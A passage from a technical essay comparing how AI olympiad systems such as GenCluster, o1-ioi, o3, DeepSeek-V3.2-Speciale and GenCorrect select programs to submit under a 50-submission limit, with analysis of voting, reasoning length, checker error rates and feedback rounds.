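| D | 30,000 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 15,000 | 4 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 25,000 | 6 | nothing | 5 | discarded |

Only A is correct. B, C and D allow an empty run, so they print 0 when every number is negative. E finds the largest single number, and F crashes when no number is positive.

If the system started with the largest cluster, it would submit B, C and D first, and all three are wrong. In the tournament, A, C and E represent their clusters and play ten games each, for a total of 15 games. If the judge usually applies the rule that a run cannot be empty, A might win nine games, C five and E one. The system would then submit A, which solves the subtask. If A failed the official tests, the system would submit C, then E, then D, the next-longest program in C's cluster.

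Without the input −2, −5, programs A, B, C, D and F would all have given the same outputs and formed one cluster of five, four of them wrong. The system would still have submitted A first, but only because A had the longest reasoning.

### Seven ways to choose from the same pool

Samadi and colleagues compared selection methods on the samples from gpt-oss-120b, with 5,000 per subtask and 50 submissions per problem:

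| How the system chose | Clusters used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | no | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning first | no | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | yes | 299.87 |
| Majority vote on outputs | yes | 314.22 |
| Tournament with random representatives | yes | 406.49 |
| Tournament ranked by average judge score | yes | 441.11 |
| Tournament ranked by wins (full GenCluster) | yes | 446.75 |

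Clustering alone made almost no difference, as taking the largest clusters first scored within a quarter of a point of choosing at random. The large gain came from having the model compare programs in a tournament, which scored 92 points more than the majority vote even when each cluster's representative was picked at random.

Using the program with the longest reasoning as the representative added another 40 points and lifted the score past the gold threshold of 438.30. Counting wins instead of averaging the judge's scores added fewer than six points. All these figures come from one pool, and a single subtask can be worth 20 points or more, so a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 40-point gain is decent but not conclusive evidence, because it might come from only two or three subtasks. The gap of more than 130 points between the majority vote and the full method is unlikely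 to be due to chance.

The ablations discussed below also used the 2025 problems. If those results guided the design, GenCluster's score slightly overstates how well the same system would do on a new olympiad.

### Why voting fails when correct programs are rare

In mathematics, a common way to use many samples is self-consistency, which selects the most frequent final answer. It works if the model's most likely answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes self-consistency more likely to select it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that on such a problem, the accuracy of self-consistency approaches zero as the number of samples grows, while the chance that at least one sample is correct approaches one.

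The same arithmetic applies to clusters. Suppose 0.2% of a model's programs for a subtask are correct, and 1% share one mistake and so give identical wrong outputs. In a pool of 1,000, the chance of at least one correct program is 86%, but the chance that the correct cluster is at least as large as the wrong one is about 1%. In a pool of 5,000, at least one correct program is almost certain, but the chance that the correct cluster is at least as large as the wrong one is less than one in a million.

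A contest system can submit a few wrong programs and still solve a subtask. With about eight submissions for the subtask, the correct cluster only has to be among the eight largest. Even this is difficult on a hard subtask, where many different mistakes may each be more common than the right solution, so voting tends to favor wrong programs. On an easy subtask, voting works but adds little, because if half the programs are correct, eight random submissions include a correct one 99.6% of the time.

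GenCluster's majority-vote baseline did slightly better than ranking by cluster size, perhaps because it counts partial agreement. For each test input, it counts how many programs in the pool gave each output, then ranks each cluster by the total count for its outputs. In the six-program example, A gets 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 votes from the five remaining programs, and the cluster of B, C and D gets 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. No other program matches A on every input, but many wrong programs match it on the easy ones, so A ends up only one vote behind. That vote comes from the second input, the only one where A's output differs from the cluster's.

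*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for a way to predict which problems are safe to vote on. It used a benchmark of hard science questions, where voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most of the problems. Neither the level of agreement among a few samples, which can agree on a wrong answer, nor the model's uncertainty about its next token could identify the problems where voting would do harm.

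### What limits the tournament

Samadi and colleagues varied the number of test inputs and measured how well the clusters separated good programs from bad. They called a program good if it matched the best score any program had achieved on its subtask, and labelled each cluster good or bad by the majority of its programs. They compared each program's cluster label with its own label using the F1 score, which is high only if the good clusters contain few bad programs and most good programs are in good clusters.

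More test inputs gave purer clusters, but also smaller and more numerous ones. An extra input can split a cluster but cannot merge two, so the tournament has more candidates to rank for the same 50 submissions. Purity is a poor target on its own because putting every program in its own cluster would make purity perfect without narrowing the choice.

Even purer clusters can contain incorrect programs. The generators produce random inputs, so a program that fails only on an unusual case may match a correct one on all 100. Samadi and colleagues point out that the variety of tests needed to tell programs apart grows quickly with the problem's complexity.

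The final score also rose as each cluster played more games, but largely levelled off after ten. With a single game, a cluster has either one win or none, so about half of all clusters tie for first place. Ten games give a usable but rough order. For example, suppose the representatives of two clusters beat a random opponent 70% and 50% of the time. If the games are independent, the weaker cluster will have at least as many wins as the stronger one 24% of the time after ten games, and about 4% of the time after 40.

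Although 40 games would give a more reliable order, playing more games hardly raised the score, which suggests that random noise was no longer the main problem. If the judge consistently picks a wrong program because its code looks tidier, repeating the comparison will not help. Samadi and colleagues suggest that the plateau may reflect limits of this kind.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found a similar weakness on the 2025 olympiad problems with a different method, in which a judge's comments guide repeated attempts. Scores were lower with a language model as judge than with a human, which the paper attributes to the model's inability to test the code. GenCluster's judge cannot run code either, but the clustering stage has already found inputs on which the competing programs disagree. Showing the judge a small input of this kind would let it work out the correct output by hand, which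 is much easier than checking a whole program.

Samadi and colleagues measured the ranking as a whole by checking where it placed the best program for each subtask. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, that program was in one of the top 50 clusters. This is a good result for a pool of 5,000, but the contest requires more, because the 50 submissions have to cover all the subtasks of a problem. A correct program in the 40th cluster will probably never be submitted if several other subtasks are also unsolved. The measure may also count subtasks where no program scored any points. "Best" means the highest score in the pool, so if every program scored zero, any of them would qualify, unless Samadi and colleagues excluded such cases.

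### o1-ioi's tuned pipeline

GenCluster's clustering method comes from OpenAI's o1-ioi, which competed in 2024. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the system drew 10,000 samples for each subtask and had the model write generators and validators. It collected 256 test inputs per subtask, again with a 75% threshold, and clustered programs whose outputs matched on all of them.

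The system scored each program using a learned scoring function, the program's errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public examples. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. For example, if two clusters score 0.9 and 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2, the system submits from the first, whose score drops to 0.7, and then moves to the second. With a wider lead, it would submit from the first cluster several times before moving on. GenCluster instead rotates through the clusters in a fixed order, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

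OpenAI set the weights by random search, simulating the submission process on earlier olympiads and keeping the values that scored best. This requires past problems with their official tests, and the best weights for one model may not suit the next. The report also gives few details of the scoring function, so nobody outside OpenAI could rebuild the system from it. GenCluster's tournament needs only a prompt and the model that wrote the programs.

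o1-ioi also made clever use of solved subtasks. Suppose it has solved a subtask with lists of up to 1,000 numbers, and a harder one allows a million. Every input for the easier subtask is also valid for the harder one, and the accepted program provides outputs that are almost certainly right. The system could therefore reject any program for the harder subtask that gave a different output on the easier inputs. An accepted program thus provides the answers that the generated test inputs lack.

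Random submissions from o1-ioi's pool would have averaged 156 points, 57 fewer than the 213 its pipeline scored. GenCluster added 147 points over random choice. These gains are weak evidence of which pipeline is better, because the models, problems and pools all differed. A model that produces more correct programs also gives its selection method more of them to choose from.

### Submitting the longest reasoning

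OpenAI used none of these steps for o3. It gave the model the complete problem, drew 1,024 samples and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, in effect those with the longest reasoning. o3 scored 395.64 on the 2024 problems, about 36 points above the gold threshold.

DeepSeek used nearly the same rule for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model that it trained only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty for long answers than it used for its standard model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the team drew 500 samples per problem, each capped at 128,000 tokens. It removed programs that failed the examples in the problem statement and samples that exceeded the cap. It then used another DeepSeek model to find and remove samples that contained a refusal or a statement that Speciale could not solve the problem. Of the rest, it submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning.

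Speciale scored 492 out of 600 on the 2025 olympiad, 54 points above the gold threshold and high enough for tenth place. Its scores on the six problems were 100, 82, 72, 100, 55 and 83. For the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the team generated only 32 samples per problem and applied the same filters. Speciale solved 10 of the 12 problems, seven of them with its first submission.

| | o1-ioi | o3 | GenCluster | Speciale |
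|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Samples | 10,000 per subtask | 1,024 per problem | 5,000 per subtask | 500 per problem |
| Tests used for selection | 256 generated inputs and public examples | none | 100 generated inputs | public examples |
| Ranking | learned score with tuned penalties | longest reasoning | pairwise comparisons | longest reasoning |
| Submitted score | 213 | 395.64 | 446.75 | 492 |
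| Random choice from the same pool | 156 | not reported | 300.10 | not reported |

Speciale beat GenCluster by 45 points using 3,000 samples in total, while GenCluster used up to 195,000. A stronger model can evidently make up for a much smaller pool of samples and a much simpler selection rule.

### Why did "longest" do badly in GenCluster?

In Samadi and colleagues' comparison, choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored 23 points less than choosing at random. Yet o3 and Speciale both reached gold with this rule. These results may not conflict, because neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek reported what random submissions from its own pool would have scored. Speciale might have scored 492 or more with 50 random programs from its filtered pool. DeepSeek could settle the question for Speciale by submitting random programs from the stored samples to the official grader.

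The 23-point deficit in GenCluster's pool is also about the size of one subtask. It is fair to conclude that the longest programs there were no better than random ones, but it is less certain that they were worse.

Evidence from other tasks mostly counts against the rule. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten reasoning models on mathematics and science and found that, among answers to the same question, shorter reasoning was more often correct. *Re²* (2026) found the same with 128 answers per problem. In the cases it examined, the long answers usually contained a serious early mistake that further reasoning rarely fixed.

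In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that longer answers from gpt-oss-120b tended to be less accurate at the high effort setting, with correlations from −0.76 to −0.97 on four mathematics and science benchmarks. They calculated each correlation from the average accuracy of just five groups of answers sorted by length, which makes the relationship look much tighter than it is for single answers. If the groups mixed easy and hard questions, part of the correlation also reflects difficulty. At low effort, the correlation was positive on three of the four benchmarks, so the relationship between length and accuracy can change even within one model.

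The closest evidence on code comes from Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*. They drew five samples for each LiveCodeBench problem and compared the shortest and longest with an average attempt:

| Model | Average attempt | Shortest of five | Longest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| Grok-3-mini | 69.5% | 69.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.6% | 79.5% | 76.8% |

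The longest program was never better than an average one, though the differences are small. These models solve most LiveCodeBench problems on a single attempt, so a long sample there may mean the model is having difficulty. None of these studies tested olympiad subtasks that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts, where the correct solution may need unusually long reasoning.

If the rule did help o3 and Speciale, several differences between the systems could explain why it failed in GenCluster. Nobody has tested these hypotheses on a common pool of programs.

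One difference between the systems is how far into the tail of longest samples each reached. OpenAI submitted the longest 5% of o3's samples. DeepSeek submitted 10% of Speciale's, which was a larger share of those that survived the filters. For GenCluster, fifty programs are about the longest 0.15% of the pool for a whole problem. Moderately long reasoning may reflect careful work, while the longest samples may come from runs in which the model was making no progress. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, where accuracy rose with length at first, peaked at 93% and fell to 44% in the longest tenth of samples. However, that comparison mixed problems of different difficulty, and the decline was much weaker for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

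DeepSeek's filters may also have removed many incorrect long samples. When a model cannot find a solution, it may reason almost to the token limit, then report failure or output a guess that fails the example tests. GenCluster's "longest" baseline had no such filter, so these samples could have filled its submissions.

The prompts also differed. o3's prompt contained the whole problem, and a longer sample may be one in which the model kept going until it had a full solution instead of stopping after a few subtasks. OpenAI says the selected programs covered many of the subtasks, if not all. GenCluster's prompts each describe a single subtask, so length cannot show whether the model went beyond a few subtasks. If the baseline picked the longest samples for a whole problem without rotating between subtasks, most of the submissions probably went to the hardest subtask. Samadi and colleagues do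 not say whether it rotated.

Some of the extra length of o3's samples may have come from checking the output of fast programs against that of slow ones, which makes a sample longer and more likely to be correct. This cannot explain Speciale's result, because DeepSeek did not let it use tools.

Longer reasoning did help in GenCluster, where choosing the program with the longest reasoning to represent each cluster scored 40 points more than choosing one at random. GenCluster compares reasoning length among programs that already agree on 100 test inputs. Runs that went badly wrong will mostly have landed in other clusters, so the remaining differences within a cluster are in speed and the handling of rare cases, where extra care could plausibly help. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's training openly, also submitted longer samples first within each subtask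 when it tested more than 40 models on the 2024 olympiad. It warned that this preference makes less sense for models that do not reason at length, but did not compare it with random choice.

### Newer selection methods

Ficek and colleagues gave reasoning length less weight and favored shorter reasoning instead of longer. Their GenCorrect system, which also revises its programs after receiving the judge's scores, normally chooses ten of 200 programs at a time, without running them on any tests. It starts with the program that ranks highest on a few simple checks, such as whether the code compiles and looks complete. It then adds the program whose text is least similar to those already chosen, until it has ten. It groups each remaining program with the most similar of the ten and submits the best-ranked program from each group. If programs tie on the earlier criteria, including code length,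 the one with fewer generated tokens ranks higher.

Comparing the text of programs takes much less compute than running tests and holding a tournament, but it can be misleading. Two programs that use the same algorithm may look different because of their layout, and an incorrect program may differ from a correct one by a single character.

For the last round of the live 2026 run, Ficek and colleagues went back to selecting programs by running them. They sampled 1,000 programs per problem and had the model write 50 generators and validators, which they used to produce 100 valid inputs. They ran every program on these inputs and ranked the programs with a scoring script that the model had written from the problem's subtask criteria. They then submitted the top ten to the judge. The script replaces GenCluster's tournament, so no model has to read the programs in pairs.

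The live run scored 535.4, which is about 14 points above the average of the five later runs that used the standard selection, but below the best of those runs. The live system also had other changes, so it is unclear from this result whether the new selection step helped.

OpenAI has moved towards using a model to select programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that in 2025 the company generated programs with several general-purpose models, then selected among them with another model and a basic heuristic. The system scored 533.29 at the Olympiad and ranked sixth. OpenAI has not published the prompt, the heuristic or the number of samples.

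At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, an experimental reasoning model both wrote programs and decided which ones to submit. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, said that the first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. A model this strong may need little help with selection on most problems, because a large share of its programs are correct, but the choice still matters on the hardest one.

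## How far scores under a submission limit fall below unlimited-submission scores

### A larger pool adds nothing to a random choice

Submitting 50 programs chosen at random from a pool of 5,000 does no better, on average, than sampling 50 and submitting them all. Random selection doesn't depend on what the programs contain, so the 50 are still independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^50 whatever the size of the pool, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct.

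If each sampled program has a 0.001 chance of solving a subtask, 50 submissions chosen at random from a pool of 5,000 solve it 5% of the time, even though the pool contains a correct program 99% of the time. Choosing at random from the pool does no better than generating a new program for each submission. This is still true if the system stops submitting to a subtask once it is solved, because a system generating new programs could do the same.

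In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare selection methods that submit one program per problem. Choosing at random among programs from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 28.9% of OJBench problems, whether the pool holds 8 programs or 64. Picking a correct program whenever the pool contains one would solve 42.2% with 8 programs and 50.0% with 64. AlphaCode's solve rate also stayed flat as its pool grew when it chose submissions at random. Under a submission limit, a larger pool therefore raises the score only if the system selects better than at random.

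At the IOI, the submission limit matters even for small sample pools. With K = 50 programs per subtask, a problem with 12 subtasks produces 600 programs but allows only 50 submissions, or about four per subtask.

A system that makes eight submissions per subtask, about the 2025 average, will solve a subtask 90% of the time if each submission has a 25% chance of being correct, assuming they succeed or fail independently. If only one program in 1,000 is correct, selection has to make correct programs 250 times as common among the submissions as in the pool.

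### GenCluster with and without the limit

Samadi and colleagues scored gpt-oss-120b's programs for the 2025 olympiad both ways, first with GenCluster choosing 50 submissions per problem and then with no limit:

| Samples per subtask (K) | Submitted score | Score@K | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 332.27 | 335.45 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 339.15 | 351.31 | 12.16 |
| 500 | 374.69 | 398.86 | 24.17 |
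| 1,000 | 418.07 | 442.21 | 24.14 |
| 5,000 | 446.75 | 499.51 | 52.76 |

NVIDIA's blog post *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve Gold Medal at IOI 2025* (2025) describes a score of 499.51 as the upper limit for GenCluster's selection.

Both scores rise with K, but the gap widens from 3 points to 53. The extra subtasks that a larger pool can solve have few correct programs, which makes those programs the hardest to pick out. If the first correct program for a subtask appears between the 1,000th and 5,000th samples, the full pool may contain only one or two correct programs. From 1,000 to 5,000 samples, Score@K rose by 57 points and the submitted score by 29.

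The tournament ranked the best program's cluster first in 17 of the 39 subtasks and in the top ten in 28. In the other 11, the system would have needed more than ten of the problem's 50 submissions to reach that cluster.

The gap did not grow steadily and was the same at 500 and 1,000 samples. The last row comes from a single run, and two subtasks could account for the whole increase between 1,000 and 5,000 samples. The size of the final gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap probably does widen overall, because the increase is large and there is a clear reason to expect it.

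Without the submission limit, 1,000 samples per subtask were enough to pass the gold threshold of 438.30. With the limit, the score at 1,000 samples was 20 points below the threshold, and 5,000 was the only pool size tested that reached gold.

GenCluster scored 153 points below the maximum of 600. Better selection among the programs it generated could have recovered about 53 of those points, but the other 100 required programs that the model never wrote. On its worst problem, it scored 22.09 out of 100. Even if the whole selection gap came from that problem, at least 25 of the 78 points lost there would have required new programs.

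### How much of the available gain selection recovers

A gap in points is hard to compare between systems, because some pools contain much more to find than others. A fairer measure is the share of the available gain that selection recovers:

(submitted score − random score) / (unlimited score − random score)

The share is 0 if selection does no better than chance and 1 if it finds everything in the pool. For the two systems with all three scores, it is:

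| | o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | GenCluster, IOI 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random submissions per problem | 156 | 300.10 |
| 50 selected submissions per problem | 213 | 446.75 |
| No limit, or 10,000 per problem for o1-ioi | 362.14 | 499.51 |
| Available gain | 206 | 199 |
| Gain recovered | 57 | 147 |
| Share recovered | 28% | 74% |

The available gains are almost equal, but GenCluster recovered more than twice as much. Luck on a few subtasks is unlikely to explain this, because GenCluster's share would fall to 28% only if it had scored about 91 points less.

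Like the raw gains, these shares allow only a rough comparison of the two methods, because the problems, models and pools differed. gpt-oss-120b's random submissions scored nearly twice as much as o1-ioi's, so correct programs were probably more common in its pool and easier to find. GenCluster also used gpt-oss-120b to judge the tournament, and a stronger model may be a better judge. A fair test would run both selection methods on the same pool.

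o1-ioi's share is also uncertain because of the inconsistent pool size in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. If the system drew 10,000 samples per subtask, not per problem, 10,000 submissions per problem covered only part of the pool. The true Score@K would then probably be higher than 362.14, and the share recovered lower than 28%.

Random choice gains nothing from a larger pool, so GenCluster's random score of 300.10 can serve as the baseline at every K. Measured from that baseline, GenCluster recovers 91% of the available gain at K = 50, 76% at 100 and 500, 83% at 1,000 and 74% at 5,000. The 91% figure is imprecise because only 35 points were available to gain. From 100 samples on, the share recovered stays fairly constant at about three-quarters, while the gap in points between the limited and unlimited scores grows more than fourfold.

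Simpler selection can recover much less of the unlimited-submission score. In the first round of GenCorrect, before any feedback from the judge, Ficek and colleagues submitted 10 of 200 programs per problem. Nano-CC scored 360.6, compared with a Score@200 of 461, and Ultra-CC scored 343.9, compared with 505.

Submitting ten randomly chosen programs would earn Score@10 on average. Interpolating between the scores at 1 and 200 samples, linearly in the logarithm of the sample count, gives a Score@10 of about 365 for Nano-CC and 391 for Ultra-CC. By that estimate, choosing programs by simple checks and differences in their text was no better than choosing at random, and may have been worse for Ultra-CC. This comparison is rough because the real curves may not be straight. The first round was also meant to provide varied programs for later rounds to improve on.

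### What each score is good for

Score@K is an upper bound on the score any selection method can achieve from a fixed pool of programs. If the score under a submission limit is far below Score@K, better selection could help a lot. When the gap is small, only better programs will raise the score much.

The submitted score shows what a system can deliver with the checks it has, under the same limit as human contestants.

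The current olympiad benchmark from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, is stricter still. The model can run the sample tests and its own tests but cannot submit programs for scoring, so it must settle on a final solution without seeing a score. An earlier version included an interactive grading tool, and Vals AI warns against comparing results from the two versions.

The main objection to unlimited-submission scores is that they rely heavily on the judge to identify the model's best programs. When o1-ioi scored 362.14, OpenAI used no selection strategy, and the score came from the best results on the official tests among up to 10,000 programs per problem. A contestant has to judge whether a program is right by reasoning and testing, which is a large part of the skill the contest measures. With enough submissions, even a random text generator would eventually earn full marks. I think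 the objection is right for contests, and o1-ioi's 362.14 is not a gold-level result in the way that o3's 395.64 is.

Outside contests, there is often no limit on checking. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof with little compute and reject it if any step is invalid, so a model that finds one valid proof in 5,000 attempts has solved the problem. The unlimited-submission score is the realistic one for such tasks. It is also useful in training, where developers run programs against tests to decide which to reward or keep as examples.

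This reply works only if the checker is reliable and takes little compute. Official contest tests take little compute, but even they pass some faulty programs. Deng and colleagues found a program with full marks on a problem from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) that contained a needless loop. On a valid input with 200,000 identical entries, the loop would run 40 billion times and exceed the time limit. Another program with full marks used zero to mark a missing value, although zero was a legal value, and failed on a 14-byte input.

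### How reliable a checker has to be

A checker can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how these mistakes limit a system that submits one program, chosen at random from those the checker accepts. Let τ be the chance that the checker accepts a correct program and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is then accepted and correct with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). With N samples, the chance of submitting a correct program is

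(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and it does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one program, and it approaches 1 as N grows. More samples therefore cannot raise the success rate above a/s. If the checker accepts right and wrong programs equally often, a/s equals p, the success rate of choosing a program at random. If it never accepts a wrong program, a/s equals 1, and the only limit is whether the pool contains a correct program that the checker will accept.

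Deng and colleagues measured both error rates for ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that they trained to check programs by writing and running its own tests. On programs from the smaller of two Qwen models, it accepted 88.8% of the correct ones and 3.6% of the wrong ones. The table applies these rates to subtasks of different difficulty and adds a hypothetical checker that accepts only 0.1% of wrong programs:

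| Correct programs in the pool | Correct among those accepted, f = 3.6% | Correct among those accepted, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

How reliable a checker needs to be depends on how rare correct programs are. If one program in 1,000 is correct, a pool of 5,000 has about five correct programs. A checker with ARBITER's error rates would accept four of them, along with about 182 wrong ones. Eight random submissions from the accepted programs would solve the subtask about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for eight from the whole pool. Submitting the whole pool would solve it every time, as long as the pool had at least one correct program. The 18% figure could be too high, because ARBITER's error rates are averages over easier problems and may be worse on a hard olympiad subtask.

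False acceptances matter less when the pool is small. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the false-acceptance rate. With five samples and f = 3.6%, the loss is at most 18 percentage points, but for large N the bound allows almost any loss. This is consistent with GenCluster's results, where the gap is small at K = 50 and much larger at K = 5,000, although GenCluster ranks programs instead of accepting or rejecting them.

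### Measured results with imperfect checkers

Deng and colleagues' results on OJBench show how much the quality of the checker matters. These are the percentages of problems solved with one submission from pools written by Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, one of the models Samadi and colleagues also tested:

| Selection method | Pool of 8 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Reward model | 37.6 | 34.9 |
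| Best earlier method | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| ARBITER, one review per program | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| ARBITER, eight reviews per program | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice | 55.6 | 62.1 |

With eight reviews, ARBITER recovered 79% of the available gain from the small pools and 76% from the large ones. Although the share hardly changed, the gap below the unlimited-submission score grew from 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points. GenCluster showed the same pattern. The reward model and the best earlier method were tested on different pools from the same solver, so small differences between them and ARBITER mean little.

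The reward model, which scores each program, did worse than random choice with the larger pools. That drop may be partly noise, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect it. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji et al., 2025) studies systems that draw N samples and submit the k with the highest scores. The paper proves that if the scorer's average squared error is ε², the loss compared with a perfect choice can be on the order of √(ε²N/k), up to a maximum of 1. The worst-case loss therefore grows with the pool until it reaches that maximum.

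Suppose a scorer is accurate on 99% of programs but gives a perfect score to the other 1%, all of which are incorrect. Its average squared error is 0.01. A pool of 5,000 programs contains about 50 of these overrated ones, enough to fill all 50 submissions. A pool of 500 contains only about five, leaving about 45 submissions for other programs.

Di and colleagues propose removing answers that appear only rarely in the pool and then choosing the highest-scoring answers from the rest. Isolated scoring mistakes then have less effect, and the worst-case loss no longer grows with N. Apart from the scorer's error on the correct answer, this loss is on the order of √(ε²/(pk)), and they prove that no method can guarantee a better rate. But if p is 1 in 5,000, k is 50 and ε² is 0.01, the expression equals 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The method suits mathematics, on which they tested it, because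 many samples can give the same final answer. In programming, it would remove a correct program that appears only once in 5,000 samples.

GenCluster's submitted score rose with every increase in pool size, but these worst cases show that a larger pool may not help. Developers therefore need to measure the submitted score at the pool size they intend to use instead of assuming it will follow Score@K.

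Checking each program several times helps only if the mistakes vary from one check to the next. Suppose a tenth of the programs are correct, and a checker accepts a correct program 90% of the time. One wrong program in ten looks convincing and passes 80% of the time, and the other wrong programs never pass. With a majority vote over many checks, nearly every correct program passes, but so does nearly every convincing wrong one. The share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 56% with one check to 53% with the vote.

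Iyengar found that repeated checks can lower this share when language models judge answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of eight judges marked the answer correct. The same did not happen on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In all eight of Deng and colleagues' comparisons, increasing the number of ARBITER reviews from one to eight improved the results, by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Each ARBITER review runs new tests, which may make repeated mistakes less likely.

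Stronger models' wrong programs can also be more convincing, and so harder for a checker to reject. ARBITER accepted 3.6% of the wrong programs from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.3% of those from the 235-billion-parameter one. Iyengar found the same tendency on three other programming benchmarks. A stronger model usually writes more correct programs too, which makes selection easier on most problems. On the hardest subtasks, where correct programs remain rare, the more convincing errors could still widen the gap between limited-submission and unlimited-submission scores.

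## Using the judge's feedback between submissions

GenCluster and o1-ioi use the judge's scores only to choose which of their already generated programs to submit next. Human contestants routinely write new programs in response to their scores. For example, a contestant whose program earns the points for small inputs but times out on large ones knows to look for a faster algorithm. Several NVIDIA systems now do something similar by showing the model its earlier programs with their results and asking for better ones.

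### Why the earlier formulas no longer apply

With feedback, samples from different rounds are not independent, because the prompt for each later round contains programs and scores from earlier rounds. Programs within a round all come from the same prompt. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K assumes that every sample has the same chance of success, p, but feedback is meant to change p between rounds.

Let q_r be the chance that the submissions in round r solve a subtask when all earlier rounds have failed. The chance of solving it within R rounds is then

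1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_R)

Suppose the first round has a 10% chance of solving the subtask. If feedback makes no difference, every later round also has a 10% chance, and five rounds solve the subtask 41% of the time. If feedback raises the chance to 30% in each later round, the total is 78%. But feedback can also lower the chance. A model that keeps repairing a program with the wrong basic approach might have only a 5% chance in each later round, for a total of 27%, and would do better to start afresh each time.

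Score@K is also no longer an upper limit, because a program written in a later round may solve a subtask that no program in the first pool solved. The correct limit for a system with feedback is the unlimited-submission score of all programs from every round of the run. To find it, researchers would have to grade every program afterwards, including those the system never submitted.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* compared the two approaches with equal numbers of samples. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and had it write 15 programs for each. In one version, the model wrote all 15 independently. In the other, it wrote them in three rounds of five. Between rounds, a judge picked the best program, and the model saw that program and one of the other four before writing more. The judge was either a human expert, who also picked the worst program as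 the second example, or the model itself, with the second example chosen at random.

| Method | Average points on five problems |
|---|---|
| One program | 77.0 |
| 15 independent programs, model picks one | 93.4 |
| 15 independent programs, best official score | 184.7 |
| Three rounds of five, model as judge | 171.7 |
| Three rounds of five, human as judge | 221.5 |

With a human judge, the revised programs scored 37 points more than the best of 15 independent ones. This difference is about twice the standard error, and each average comes from only five trials. The 184.7 score counts only the best single program for each problem, and combining the best results on each subtask would raise it. The sampling temperature was just 0.1, so the independent programs probably varied little, which favors revision in this comparison.

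When the model judged its own programs, it scored 78 points more by revising them than by picking from 15 independent programs. This difference is much too large to be due to chance. Revision can therefore help even when the model receives no official scores.

### How GenCorrect works

Ficek and colleagues designed GenCorrect around the olympiad's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which it divides into five rounds of ten. In the first round, the model receives only the problem and writes up to 200 programs. The software submits ten that pass its simple checks and differ in their text, and it chooses all ten before receiving any scores.

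The judge returns a score for every subtask, and the software records the best score so far on each. From the second round on, the prompt includes this record, the maximum score for each subtask and some earlier programs with their own subtask scores. The main text of the paper describes three such programs:

- the strongest one overall
- one that helps with the subtask where the most points are missing
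- one that does well across all the subtasks with points missing

An appendix adds a fourth, the highest-scoring submission from the latest round.

The prompt instructs the model to choose one subtask that is not yet fully solved: the one with the most points missing, unless another looks clearly easier to improve. The model may borrow ideas from the earlier programs or start from scratch, which makes it less likely to keep repairing a bad approach.

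The IOI keeps the best result for each subtask, so a new program only has to do well on the subtask it targets. Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. In the first round, one program solves the first two subtasks and another earns 15 points on the third, for a total of 65. In the second round, the model sees both programs and writes one that solves the third subtask but fails the other two. This program would earn only 50 points by itself, but it raises the total to 100.

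GenCorrect uses only the scores from the judge's feedback. Its prompt leaves out the reason a test case scored low, so the model has to work that out from the code.

The models were trained on this kind of revision. Some of their training examples came from giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a problem with an earlier solution and asking it for a better one. A model without such training might gain less from the later rounds, but Ficek and colleagues did not test this.

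### Five rounds on the 2025 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues ran GenCorrect five times with each of their two contest models and averaged the scores:

| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| After round one (10 submissions per problem) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| After round five (50 submissions per problem) | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Gain | 107.6 | 158.1 |
| Score@200, without feedback | 461 | 505 |

Ultra-CC passed the gold threshold of 438.30 after three rounds and Nano-CC after four.

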